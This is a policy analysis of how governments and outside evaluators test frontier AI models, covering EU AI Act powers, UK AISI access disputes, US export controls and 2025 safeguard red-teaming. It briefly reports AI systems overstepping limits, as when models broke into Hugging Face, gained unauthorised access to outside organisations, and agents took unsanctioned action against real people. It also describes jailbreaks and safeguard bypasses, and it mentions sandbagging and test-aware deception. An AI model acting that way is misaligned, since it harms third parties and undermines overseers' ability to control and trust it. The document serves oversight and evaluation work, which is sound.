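The table shows how a developer can object at each stage under Article 101 and the implementing regulation.

| What the developer objects to | What it can do | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| A deadline | Ask for more time, with reasons, before the deadline passes | The Commission can refuse if the delay would harm its investigation |
| An outside expert | Submit reasoned objections | The Commission may dismiss the expert if the objections clearly prove that the expert is unqualified or not independent |
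| Preliminary findings | Reply in writing, with evidence | At least 21 days to reply and at most 50 pages, not counting annexes |
| Evidence it has not seen | Ask to see the case file | Only after the preliminary findings, and only its outside lawyers and experts may see some documents |
| Disclosure of its secrets | Object within a week | The Commission can overrule the objection, but must give reasons |
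| A fine | Appeal to the Court of Justice of the European Union | The court can cancel or reduce the fine, but also increase it |

The developer cannot veto an evaluation at any of these steps. It could ask the EU courts to annul the decision demanding access, as companies can with other binding Commission decisions, but suing does not by itself suspend the decision.

### Use of the powers by December 2026

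The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers before the AI Office, reported that companies whose models carry systemic risk had to answer additional questions. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) reported more than thirty recipients and described two sets of questions, one on the safety of the most advanced models and the other on copyright and transparency.

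Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relayed a Euronews report that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests about incidents that summer. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The AI Office had judged the documents the companies volunteered to be insufficient. If their answers to the formal requests also fall short, it will have grounds for an evaluation under Article 92.

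The Commission does not appear to have carried out such an evaluation by early December 2026, although the AI Office has used its power to ask questions, according to the public record. An evaluation could be under way without the public knowing, because neither Article 92 nor the implementing regulation requires the Commission to announce it.

### What the Code of Practice adds

The Act requires developers to evaluate models with systemic risk, but it does not require them to use outside evaluators. The commitment to do so comes from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Companies sign the Code voluntarily and can follow it to show that they comply with the Act.

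The Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, in the version published by the Future of Life Institute, sets the rules on outside testers. Before a company releases a model, it must assess at least four kinds of risk: loss of human control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For each risk, qualified independent evaluators must test the model alongside the company's own staff, unless an exception applies.

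The developer chooses these evaluators and explains its choice to the AI Office, which has no say in it. The evaluators need expertise in the risk in question, experience testing models and proper security arrangements, and they must agree to protect any commercial secrets they need to access. In an Article 92 evaluation, by contrast, the Commission picks the expert and the developer can only object.

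Evaluators should get "adequate" access, information, time and resources. Depending on the test, that may include access to the model's internal activity, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model if the company has one. The company should also provide enough computing power to repeat tests, and engineers who can fix faults that would make the model look weaker than it is. It may not store or analyse the evaluators' inputs or the model's outputs without the evaluators' permission.

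The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate period for most risks and methods, but does not set a fixed minimum. This is still more definite than anything in the published British and American documents. The period includes designing, debugging and analysing the tests, so the evaluators might have the model itself for only part of it.

A developer does not need outside evaluators if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already gone through the full assessment or was on the market before the Code appeared. The new model must score no higher on tests of general and dangerous abilities, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk, and there must be no other reason to think it more dangerous. The exemption saves effort on smaller versions of existing models, and a company's most capable new model should rarely qualify. The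 developer makes the comparison itself, and the AI Office sees the justification only when it receives the company's report on the model.

The other exception applies when a company looks for qualified evaluators early enough and can't find any. A public call open for 20 business days would count as an adequate search. The company can go ahead without evaluators as long as it allows for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This is reasonable while qualified evaluators are scarce, but it could reward a company that offers terms no good evaluator would accept.

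The Code also provides for outside testing after release. Signatories give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable released version and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, again unless the model counts as similarly safe. They publish their criteria for selecting these evaluators. They also promise not to retaliate against evaluators who follow stated rules, and not to delay publication of findings for more than 30 business days except in exceptional cases, such as when publishing would increase the danger.

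These promises cover only the companies that signed. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. In April 2026, Meta and the Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai were not on the list. They still have to obey the Act if they offer models in the EU, and the Commission can evaluate their models just as it can signatories' models. But they can use other means to try to show that they comply, and those might not involve an outside evaluator.

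A signatory that breaks the Code does not automatically become liable for a fine. Fines under Article 101 are for breaches of the Act, and the Commission takes commitments under the Code into account when it sets the amount. But the company would lose its simplest defence against a charge that its own testing was inadequate.

### Testing before release

It is not entirely clear whether the AI Office can evaluate a model before its release. *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026) reported that it can. Article 92 does not mention release, but the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 92 Power to conduct evaluations*, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A developer could argue that the Commission has no power over an unreleased model. The same exclusion may explain why lawyers disagree about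 whether the Act covers the OpenAI incident, since OpenAI was internally testing the models involved.

There are also arguments that the AI Office can act before a model is released. The emergency power to keep a model off the market would make little sense if the Commission had to wait for the model's release, and under the Code, developers should manage risks during development. Developers must also notify the Commission when a model meets the criteria for systemic risk, so the AI Office may know about it before launch. A court might accept these arguments, but until one has ruled, the AI Office's legal authority is much clearer once a model is on the market.

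The Code's reporting deadlines also favour testing after release. A signatory must give the AI Office its full report on a model's risks by the day it places the model on the market, or up to 15 business days later if it is acting in good faith and supplies an interim report. The public could therefore be using a model for three weeks before the regulator sees the full test results. The company may redact the report only where national security laws that bind it require this, so the US government could limit what European officials learn about an American model.

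An early draft of the Code would have given the AI Office a larger role. According to The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models*, the draft committed companies to enough independent testing before deployment, "such as by the AI Office" and suitable outside evaluators. The final version kept the outside evaluators but dropped the reference to testing by the AI Office. As a result, no European rule routinely requires a government test before launch, whereas UK AISI and CAISI have often tested unreleased models despite having no legal power to require it.

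### Staff and secure facilities

The AI Office may also lack the people to use its powers often. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter expected the systemic-risk rules to apply to about 5 to 15 companies. If there are 15, the unit has two or three people for each, and they also have to read reports and follow up incidents.

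In a statement published with the Code, those experts had called for 100 staff in the AI Office's safety unit. They cited UK AISI as a model because it pays technical staff well above normal government rates and recruits directly from the leading developers. The Digital Omnibus calls on the Commission to give the AI Office adequate staff and technical resources, but only in a recital, which explains the law's purpose, and subject to the usual budget process. Mätzler noted that the AI Office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. Hiring outside experts would also help, though the Commission would still need enough skilled staff to choose them and judge their work.

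The Commission can demand a model's weights, but neither the Act nor the implementing regulation sets up a secure site to hold them. A copy on the Commission's own computers would be a valuable target for thieves, and Article 78 would make the Commission responsible for guarding it. The AI Office could instead test on the developer's infrastructure, which the regulation permits and which is probably safer for most tests. But the developer would then keep physical control of the computers during the test, much as it does when it volunteers a model to UK AISI.

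## Deciding which government tests a model and when

The European Commission can order a developer to open a model to testers, but UK AISI and CAISI depend on the developer's agreement. Developers and governments have argued about pre-release access since UK AISI's first months. In 2024 and 2025 they disagreed about what companies had promised. In 2026 the American government began to influence whether foreign evaluators could test American models.

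### Whether companies had promised Britain access

At the end of the Bletchley summit, the prime minister announced a "landmark agreement" between governments and companies to test new models before release. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, also welcomed the companies' agreement to "deepen the privileged access that the UK has to their models". A week later a junior minister, Scully (2023), told Parliament that companies had made "commitments" to work with the new institute to allow pre-deployment testing. The text the participants agreed to contains no such commitment, so the two ministers either overstated what was agreed or were describing unpublished private assurances.

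In spring 2024 Politico reported that most of the companies had failed to share models with the institute before deployment. The AI Safety Newsletter's summary of the article named OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and said that only Google DeepMind had shared its models. Anthropic had released Claude 3, then the most powerful publicly available language model, without giving the institute time to test it. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, told Politico that companies couldn't jump through hoops in every jurisdiction and that Meta's main relationship was with the American institute.

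Some evidence suggests that this reporting was wrong or incomplete. In May 2024 the AI Security Institute, as it is now called, wrote that it had seen "real engagement from the leading companies" on pre-deployment testing and would share more in due course. It did not name the companies, and "engagement" could mean talks about access as well as access itself. One commentator in an online discussion said that people at the institute and at one of the developers had privately described the article as very wrong and said that DeepMind was not the only company sharing unreleased models. This account is second-hand and anonymous, so it is weak evidence. But the commentator gave a plausible reason for the lack of a public correction, which is that information about unreleased models is secret.

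The claim about Claude 3 looks fairly well supported, because Clark's on-the-record remarks fit it. The claim that DeepMind was alone is much weaker. Nobody has produced a written promise that any company broke. However, the companies do not appear to have publicly corrected Sunak's account, and they must have known that many people believed it.

### The complaint about Gemini 2.5 Pro

The next dispute concerned Google DeepMind, the company that had done best in 2024. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025. On 29 August the activist group PauseAI UK published a letter in which 60 British lawmakers, including the former defence secretary Des Browne, complained that Google had released the model without giving details of its safety testing. They said this "sets a dangerous precedent" and asked the company to clarify its commitment.

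TIME then established that Google DeepMind had not given UK AISI access to the model before deployment, according to *60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge*. A company spokesperson told TIME that it had shared the model with UK AISI. Both statements can be true if Google shared the model after releasing it. A test after release can still reveal problems to the government and lead to a fix, but it can't influence the decision to launch.

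The lawmakers had a stronger case than the critics of 2024, because developers had by then publicly committed to safety testing and transparency. Hersey (2025) pointed out in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing* that these commitments were voluntary and that no rulebook obliged a company to share a model. Hersey also reported that campaigners thought Google DeepMind was failing to meet its commitments by releasing models in a novel way. A developer that opens a model to the public in stages can argue that the early stages are not yet a release, so a promise to test "before release" applies later than most people would expect.

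### Mythos Preview and the European Union

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview but kept it from the public, fearing it could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, 2026) reports that UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to get access for safety testing. UK AISI published findings six days after the announcement, so it must have done much of the work beforehand or very quickly afterwards.

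The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had to wait until September to begin testing an Anthropic model of this class, after months of talks. It was getting Mythos 5 when Anthropic's approved partners already had Mythos 5.1, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The EU's AI Office could not have compelled Anthropic to provide access in April, because its enforcement powers did not begin until August.

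Anthropic chose which foreign government would test the model. It may have picked UK AISI because the institute had the staff and experience to start immediately. Even so, European officials could not appeal the decision, and Britain's advantage depended on Anthropic remaining free to choose.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic lost that freedom on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department restricted access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In the weeks before launching Fable 5, Anthropic had let the American government, UK AISI, private organisations and its own staff attack the model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) put the total testing time at thousands of hours. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, a method that gets round the safeguards for a wide range of requests.

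Soon after the launch, Amazon researchers reported a way to bypass the model's safeguards and get it to identify software vulnerabilities, according to Reuters journalists Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman. Anthropic replied that the demonstration it had reviewed found only a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could find without any bypass. It also complained that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in statute.

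The Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which tells a company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter required a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, could use either of two models. The letter did not prohibit use by Americans, but Anthropic said it couldn't separate users by nationality at such short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. The Congressional Research Service was right about the effect but left out the licensing step when it told Congress that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model.

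The department cited two legal grounds:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, which allows a licence requirement where there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

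Lawfare, a publication on national security law, judged that the order had at least a plausible legal framework. Such a letter takes effect immediately, without the public consultation a new regulation would need. The department had used such letters before for goods, including Nvidia products bound for China, according to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026). S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that no other agencies had reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to.

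The legal difficulty is whether answering a prompt counts as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that it probably does not, because the user receives only a reply, not the model's weights or code. The department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to let the department regulate remote access, which would be unnecessary if it already had the power. The government could answer that foreigners can copy a model's abilities by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the replies. But the government's second legal ground concerns particular countries, and the letter applied to every foreigner.

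Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June. The department lifted the controls a week later, so a court may never decide the question.

As written, the letter also applied to UK AISI, because the regulations count foreign organisations as foreign persons. Britain and the European Union asked for exemptions, but reports at the time suggested that Washington would not grant Britain's request (Chandler, 2026, *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Withdrawal Underscores Importance and Difficulty of ‘sovereign AI’ Strategies*). The first exemptions, on 26 June, went to American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, and allowed their foreign employees to use Mythos 5 too. Allied governments' evaluators apparently still could not use the model.

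The department attached conditions when it lifted the controls. Anthropic agreed to work with the government on protocols for these two models and "future models", Thomas and colleagues reported, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if the company broke its commitments. Fable 5 returned with a system for verifying users' nationality, according to SC Magazine UK. If that system works, a later order could cut off foreign users and evaluators without disrupting American customers, which would make it much easier for Washington to issue one.

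### Mythos 5.1 and the White House request

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to approved partners on 1 September. About a week later, the Financial Times reported that UK AISI had not received the model before launch, although comparable American organisations had. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) likewise described Anthropic as having declined to submit it.

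Mythos 5.1 may well be the first major model that Anthropic withheld from UK AISI after starting regular testing with the institute. Some coverage made broader claims. The Next Web, relaying the Financial Times, wrote that nobody had previously kept a major model from the institute before launch, which overlooks Gemini 2.5 Pro. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* called it the first such case for an Anthropic model, which conflicts with the reporting on Claude 3.

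Anthropic gave no public reason for leaving UK AISI out. In its launch announcement, the company said that Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of American organisations and that it was coordinating with the US government to reach more domestic and international partners. British officials suspected a broader protectionist shift among American companies. Publicly, the Cabinet Office told ITPro that the institute was still collaborating with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ahead of its public release only the week before.

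On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to keep new models from UK AISI until the American government had tested them. According to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), the stated aim was to make sure that American systems were secure before anyone shared the models with partners. A senior official told Politico that the developers were American companies and that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model".

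That last claim is hard to reconcile with the earlier cases. UK AISI had worked on Fable 5 in the same weeks as the American government, and it had tested GPT-6 Astra about three weeks before Politico's report. The policy may have been only that the Americans should start first, or the official may have described a new rule as an old one.

The request may explain why Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, but the reports do not establish this. Politico wrote that Anthropic appeared to have agreed to the request, and the company had good reason to follow Washington's wishes after June. According to ITPro, it had offered the American government expanded early access to end the export controls. However, none of these reports gives a date for the request, which Politico revealed more than three weeks after Mythos 5.1 came out. Anthropic could have acted on an earlier instruction, on its undertakings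 to the Commerce Department, or unprompted, out of caution. The table separates on-the-record statements from claims that rest on press reports and unnamed officials. Most of its detail comes from *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

| Claim | On the record | Press reports and unnamed sources |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI did not get Mythos 5.1 before launch | Its director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the lack of access | The Financial Times reported it first |
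| The White House asked both companies to wait | No confirmation | An American official and a second person told Politico, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg |
| The request caused Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1 | No confirmation, and Anthropic declined to comment | Politico wrote that Anthropic appeared to have agreed to the request |
| OpenAI complied | No confirmation, and OpenAI declined to comment | Reports said that UK AISI would not get the new models |

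The request itself is well supported, since officials from both governments described it. How the companies responded is much less certain.

### The reversal and later models

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had dropped the request and that Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, had lobbied for the change. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately answer questions about it, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

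Narayan confirmed the outcome the next day. He said that Britain had worked closely with the United States to keep its access, and that he was "very confident" UK AISI could test the latest models. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) also quoted his warning that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Neither government appears to have published the terms. The United States may have dropped its demand to test first, or may have agreed only that UK AISI could begin before the public launch.

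The AI Security Institute did test OpenAI's later models. On 1 December it published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which covers a model that OpenAI had released only in November. The testers used the model with its cyber safeguards disabled, which an ordinary customer could not do, so OpenAI must have cooperated. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the model succeeded in all 12 attempts. The results appeared so soon after the release that the testers probably had the model before launch, but the publication date alone can't prove that.

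There is less evidence for Anthropic. The Next Web had suggested that the company's next frontier model would show whether Mythos 5.1 was an exception. Narayan's assurance suggests that it was, but does not name an Anthropic model that UK AISI tested before release.

### The case for testing first at home

The White House's security argument has some force. A model that excels at finding software flaws could reveal weaknesses in American government systems, and officials would want to repair them before more people had the model. But UK AISI's tests add little exposure compared with a release to dozens of private companies, because it normally sends prompts to the developer's computers instead of receiving a copy of the model, and it limits access to listed staff. The argument also barely applies to tests for other dangers, such as help with biological weapons.

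A single lead tester would be simpler for developers, as Clegg argued in 2024. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* warns that companies could face a patchwork of overlapping national evaluations, although it also says that government institutes have valuable security information that companies lack. The Bletchley statement's wording on models developed in a government's own country gives some support to the idea of a single lead tester. But it also said that governments would plan to share the results with other countries where the model would be deployed, and none of the accounts of the September request mentions an offer to do so.

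Shared results would be a poor substitute for a second test. The first government would have chosen the tasks, the effort spent on elicitation and the baseline, and the second would inherit any mistakes. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" and said that UK AISI had more overall capacity than CAISI. A rule that puts CAISI, the smaller organisation, first and may exclude UK AISI is a poor way to find dangerous abilities.

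In the Fable 5 case, Amazon's researchers found a bypass after two governments, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours looking for weaknesses. This supports using several testers, because more testers with different methods would probably find more weaknesses. It also shows the limits of that approach, since UK AISI's participation had not prevented the problem.

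A second government may also have fewer reasons to go easy on the developer. American agencies want to use these models, and CAISI's duties include protecting American technology from foreign regulation. Britain has different interests, though it is not neutral either, since it has signed partnerships with the same companies and wants their investment.

The harm from making UK AISI wait for an American review depends largely on timing. Suppose a developer has a model ready 30 days before launch. If the American review takes all 30 days, UK AISI cannot test the model before release. If it takes ten days, UK AISI has 20 left, perhaps enough for automated tests and some expert probing but not for several weeks of specialist work. The two governments could instead test at the same time, since a developer can give both access to the model on its own computers. The Americans could still ask for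 a few days' head start to look for flaws in their own systems. This would address most of the stated security concern and still let UK AISI test the model before release.

### When the developer's government takes control

Mandatory testing might have helped UK AISI with Google DeepMind in 2025, but it would do less when the obstacle is the developer's own government. Critics usually see the institute's weakness as its dependence on companies. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, said that an institute relying on companies to volunteer their models "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory.

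In April 2026 Anthropic alone decided that UK AISI should test Mythos Preview. In June the Commerce Department took over decisions about foreign access, and by September the White House was trying to set the order of testing, though only by request. Anthropic lost some of its control over the test without UK AISI gaining any. The institute still could not choose the model or the date, and it now needed two parties to agree instead of one. Britain regained access because a minister lobbied for it, and the institute could not have achieved this with scientific arguments alone.

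Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, expects more of this, because Washington increasingly treats its AI lead as a security asset and may see foreign testing as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. He called any British AI strategy that relies on UK AISI beyond the next two years "unserious". That may be too pessimistic, given that the White House changed course within three weeks, but the speed of the change also shows how fragile the arrangement is. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) had already criticised the administration's repeated changes of position in June.

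A paper publicised by the University of Surrey recommends that countries negotiate access guarantees with other governments instead of through commercial contracts. This is the right approach because only the US government can promise not to tell a developer to withhold a model. To be useful to UK AISI, a guarantee would have to explicitly cover pre-deployment testing and exempt the institute's staff from export controls on the models they test. It would also have to bind the Commerce Department, which acted in June without warning and without a review by other agencies.

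## Setting the depth of access, the time and the budget

After agreeing to a test, a developer still has to decide how much of the model to open up, for how many days and with how much computing power. Shallow access, a short window and a small budget more often cause a test to miss a dangerous ability the model has (a false negative) than to report one it lacks (a false positive), so they tend to make a model look safer than it is. This may benefit a developer close to a launch, even if the developer never intended it.

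### The access UK AISI asked for

In October 2024 the AI Security Institute said that outside evaluators need a developer to give them a helpful-only version of the model, the ability to switch safeguards on and off, access to fine-tuning, and regular technical discussions with its staff.

An evaluator without a helpful-only version of a model can mistake a refusal for inability and understate what the model can do. UK AISI wants both this version and the one the developer will release. The helpful-only version shows what someone could get from the model after bypassing its refusals, and the release version shows how hard bypassing them would be. An evaluator who had the helpful-only version alone would overstate the danger to the public.

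Developers train refusals into the model itself, but many other safeguards are separate programs that scan requests and answers and block the harmful ones. A tester who can't switch these off doesn't know which layer stopped an attack, and might conclude that the model is well behaved when a filter blocked the attack. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a test, on a set of cybersecurity tasks, of the best universal jailbreak that the company's automated search had found. With blocking turned off, the model succeeded on 83.0% of the tasks, almost the same as the 83.6% it managed without the jailbreak. With the safeguards on, the attack at first succeeded on 10% of tasks, and on none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards. Someone who saw only the final figure would not know how much the protection depended on blocking.

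Fine-tuning access matters because a determined group could train a model further on its own examples, which can weaken the model's refusals or improve a skill. An evaluator who can't do the same will underestimate what such a group could achieve. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) consider this access especially valuable when users can modify the model, either because its weights are public or because the developer sells fine-tuning. For other models, a developer can fairly reply that its customers couldn't reproduce the result, although someone who stole the weights could.

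Discussions with the company's staff help an evaluator avoid recording a fault in its own set-up as a limit of the model, because the company's engineers know which prompts and tools get the best performance from it. UK AISI also wants to see the company's internal results, because a large gap between the two sets of scores suggests that one side made an error. Even a brief assurance can help. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI once confirmed to METR, a non-profit evaluator, that METR's findings did not contradict its own. Such an assurance reveals very little about the model but, if honest, rules out a serious underestimate.

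The drawback is that the evaluator relies on the company it is testing, although preregistration limits how much the company's advice can influence the conclusions.

### Three levels of access

Evaluators and companies have had no common way to describe how much access a test involved. Charnock and colleagues propose one that separates access to the model, information about it and time. They define three levels, each including everything in the one before.

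| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Inputs and outputs, the model's written reasoning, helpful-only versions, versions from different points in training, and a switch for the filters | Also fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, control over how the model selects words, the probability of each word, and the filters' verdicts | Also a full view of the model's internal activity and the ability to change it, fine-tuning towards a goal the evaluator defines, and direct access to the filters |
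| Information | An outline of the training data, the standing instructions and tools the model will have, statements about internal tests, and how the safeguards work and perform | Also detailed descriptions of the company's test methods, and the settings used in the released product | Also a breakdown of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts, and the thresholds at which filters act |
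| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested use | Minor updates and low-risk models | Models with a significant jump in ability | Step changes in ability, or cases where the release decision depends on the results |

The paper calls these levels black-box, grey-box and white-box access. Its black-box level includes more than the term suggests, because evaluators get a helpful-only version of the model and can switch off the filters, which customers who send prompts to a released model cannot do. Most of the model access that UK AISI requested in 2024 was black-box, and only fine-tuning was grey-box.

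Deeper access can partly make up for a short test. The second level, for example, includes word probabilities, which show how likely the model was to choose each word. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in a thousand tries, an evaluator who can only read answers may need thousands of them to notice, but one who can see the probabilities can estimate the rate from far fewer.

At the third level, evaluators can look inside the model for abilities it is not displaying. This could reveal sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on a test. The evidence that such methods work comes from open-weight models. Based on public information, outside evaluators had apparently not yet tried white-box access on a closed model as of January 2026.

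More of one kind of access can't always make up for a lack of another. Extra documents are of little use to a team without time to read them. And if a model contains a backdoor (hidden behaviour set off by a particular trigger), evaluators may not find it from the model's answers, even with complete documentation.

The scheme is weaker on time. The first two levels have the same minimum of 20 business days, even though the paper describes the first as leaving too little time to rerun tests or design new ones. The figure comes from the EU's Code of Practice. The paper also matches its levels to the Code's standards for "appropriate" access, but that matching is the paper's own interpretation.

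They also argue that leading companies could offer the second level now. This is plausible, because companies had already provided most of its parts to someone. The main objection is security. In July 2026, AI agents that UK AISI was testing with some safety filters disabled took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, according to its *Incident Report*.

### How many days a test needs

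The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) described three tiers of testing in the same 2024 document that contains its access list. The tiers show how much time different conclusions require. Red-teaming here means attacking a system as an adversary would.

| Tier | Work | Time | When UK AISI would use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, light | Automated tests on many subjects | A few days, or 1–2 weeks with checking and reporting | To find possible concerns quickly |
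| 2, standard | Elicitation by hand, new attack strategies and some expert red-teaming | 1–2 weeks | When tier 1 suggests a rise in a worrying ability |
| 3, elevated | Full expert red-teaming, sometimes with studies of how much the model helps people | Several weeks | When the rise is large or tier 2 results are concerning |

UK AISI warned against basing strong claims on automated tests alone, so a meaningful conclusion about a worrying model needs at least the second tier. If the third tier takes three weeks, running all three in sequence would take five to seven weeks. Twenty business days would cover the first two and perhaps the start of the third.

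Evaluators have often had little time. Charnock and colleagues report that UK AISI and Apollo Research, an outside evaluator that looks for deceptive behaviour in models, had under a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Apollo was concerned that the model's low rate of deception might partly reflect its awareness of being tested. Charnock and colleagues suggest that full internal reports and transcripts could help to show whether it did. But a team with a few days would struggle to read that material, let alone design a better test.

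In a January 2026 paper, Charnock and colleagues reported finding no company that gave outsiders more than 20 business days of access. OpenAI says it has since given four private red-teaming organisations more than a month to test GPT-5.6, starting on 3 June 2026. It published its report on the model on 9 July.

Evaluators also need more time as safeguards improve. The AI Security Institute compared two models released six months apart and found that one took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak for certain kinds of harmful request. At that ratio, an attack that took one person an hour on the weaker model would take a working week on the stronger one. An evaluator with only three days might report that the stronger model's safeguards had held. But the institute found vulnerabilities in every system it tested, so failing to find a jailbreak in a few days is weak evidence that none exists.

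Developers have reasonable objections to long tests. Their staff must support the evaluators, the launch may be delayed, and the model may change so much during testing that the results apply to a version nobody will use. A longer window doesn't have to make that last problem worse, because an evaluator could do the slow work on a proxy model and then repeat only the automated tests on the final version.

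### The safeguard tests of 2025

The best-documented examples of deep access come from 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic let CAISI and UK AISI attack their safeguards over several months. The two companies published their accounts on the same day in September.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes two separate projects. In one, CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. OpenAI gave CAISI's team early access to learn how the system worked, and the team attacked the product after its release in July. The team found two previously unknown vulnerabilities that, in certain circumstances, could have let a skilled attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in.

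CAISI at first thought that OpenAI's other protections made these two flaws useless to an attacker. After further analysis, it combined them with a way of hijacking the agent and produced an attack that worked about half the time. If the test had ended a little earlier, CAISI would probably have reported both flaws as harmless. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of hearing about it. But although CAISI had early access, it found the vulnerabilities only after the product was public.

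UK AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May and was still testing them when OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI gave the testers helpful-only models, unreleased prototypes of the safeguards and its internal policy on biological misuse. The testers could also read the reasoning of the model that monitored conversations for danger. OpenAI disabled some protections during testing, including the system that bans suspicious accounts. The two teams met about once a week, and OpenAI built special configurations in response to the testers' findings.

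This work produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led to engineering fixes, and others to changes in how OpenAI enforced its policies or to further training of its classifiers. OpenAI did not say how long these fixes took, so the one-day figure applies only to CAISI's findings. By the end, UK AISI thought the safeguards were substantially stronger. Its testers could still find universal attacks, but developing one triggered so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before they finished.

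Anthropic gave both institutes several versions of its constitutional classifiers, which detect attempts to get round a model's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), testers had models ranging from unprotected to fully protected, so they could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then adapt it to each added defence. They also had design documents, lists of known weaknesses and the classifiers' scores as they tested, so they could see whether a failed attack had nearly succeeded. At critical times they were in daily contact with Anthropic's staff.

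Both before and after the models' release, the testers found ways to disguise harmful requests so that the classifiers missed them. Anthropic patched some of these individually. One attack exposed a more general weakness, so the company restructured its safeguards.

These are mainly the companies' own accounts, and both companies gain from showing that voluntary cooperation works. The government bodies agreed with them but added little detail. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirmed that the institute's tests had benefited from in-depth access, including non-public tools and details of the safeguards. Nobody tested how much a second team with only ordinary access would have missed. Still, a tester who can read why a monitor blocked an attack will improve the attack faster than one who sees only that it failed.

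The same advantage makes the results harder to interpret. OpenAI pointed out that real attackers would not have these tools and would find some of the failures much harder to discover. Deep access helps evaluators find out whether a weakness exists, but they also need to test the ordinary product to judge how likely an attacker is to find it.

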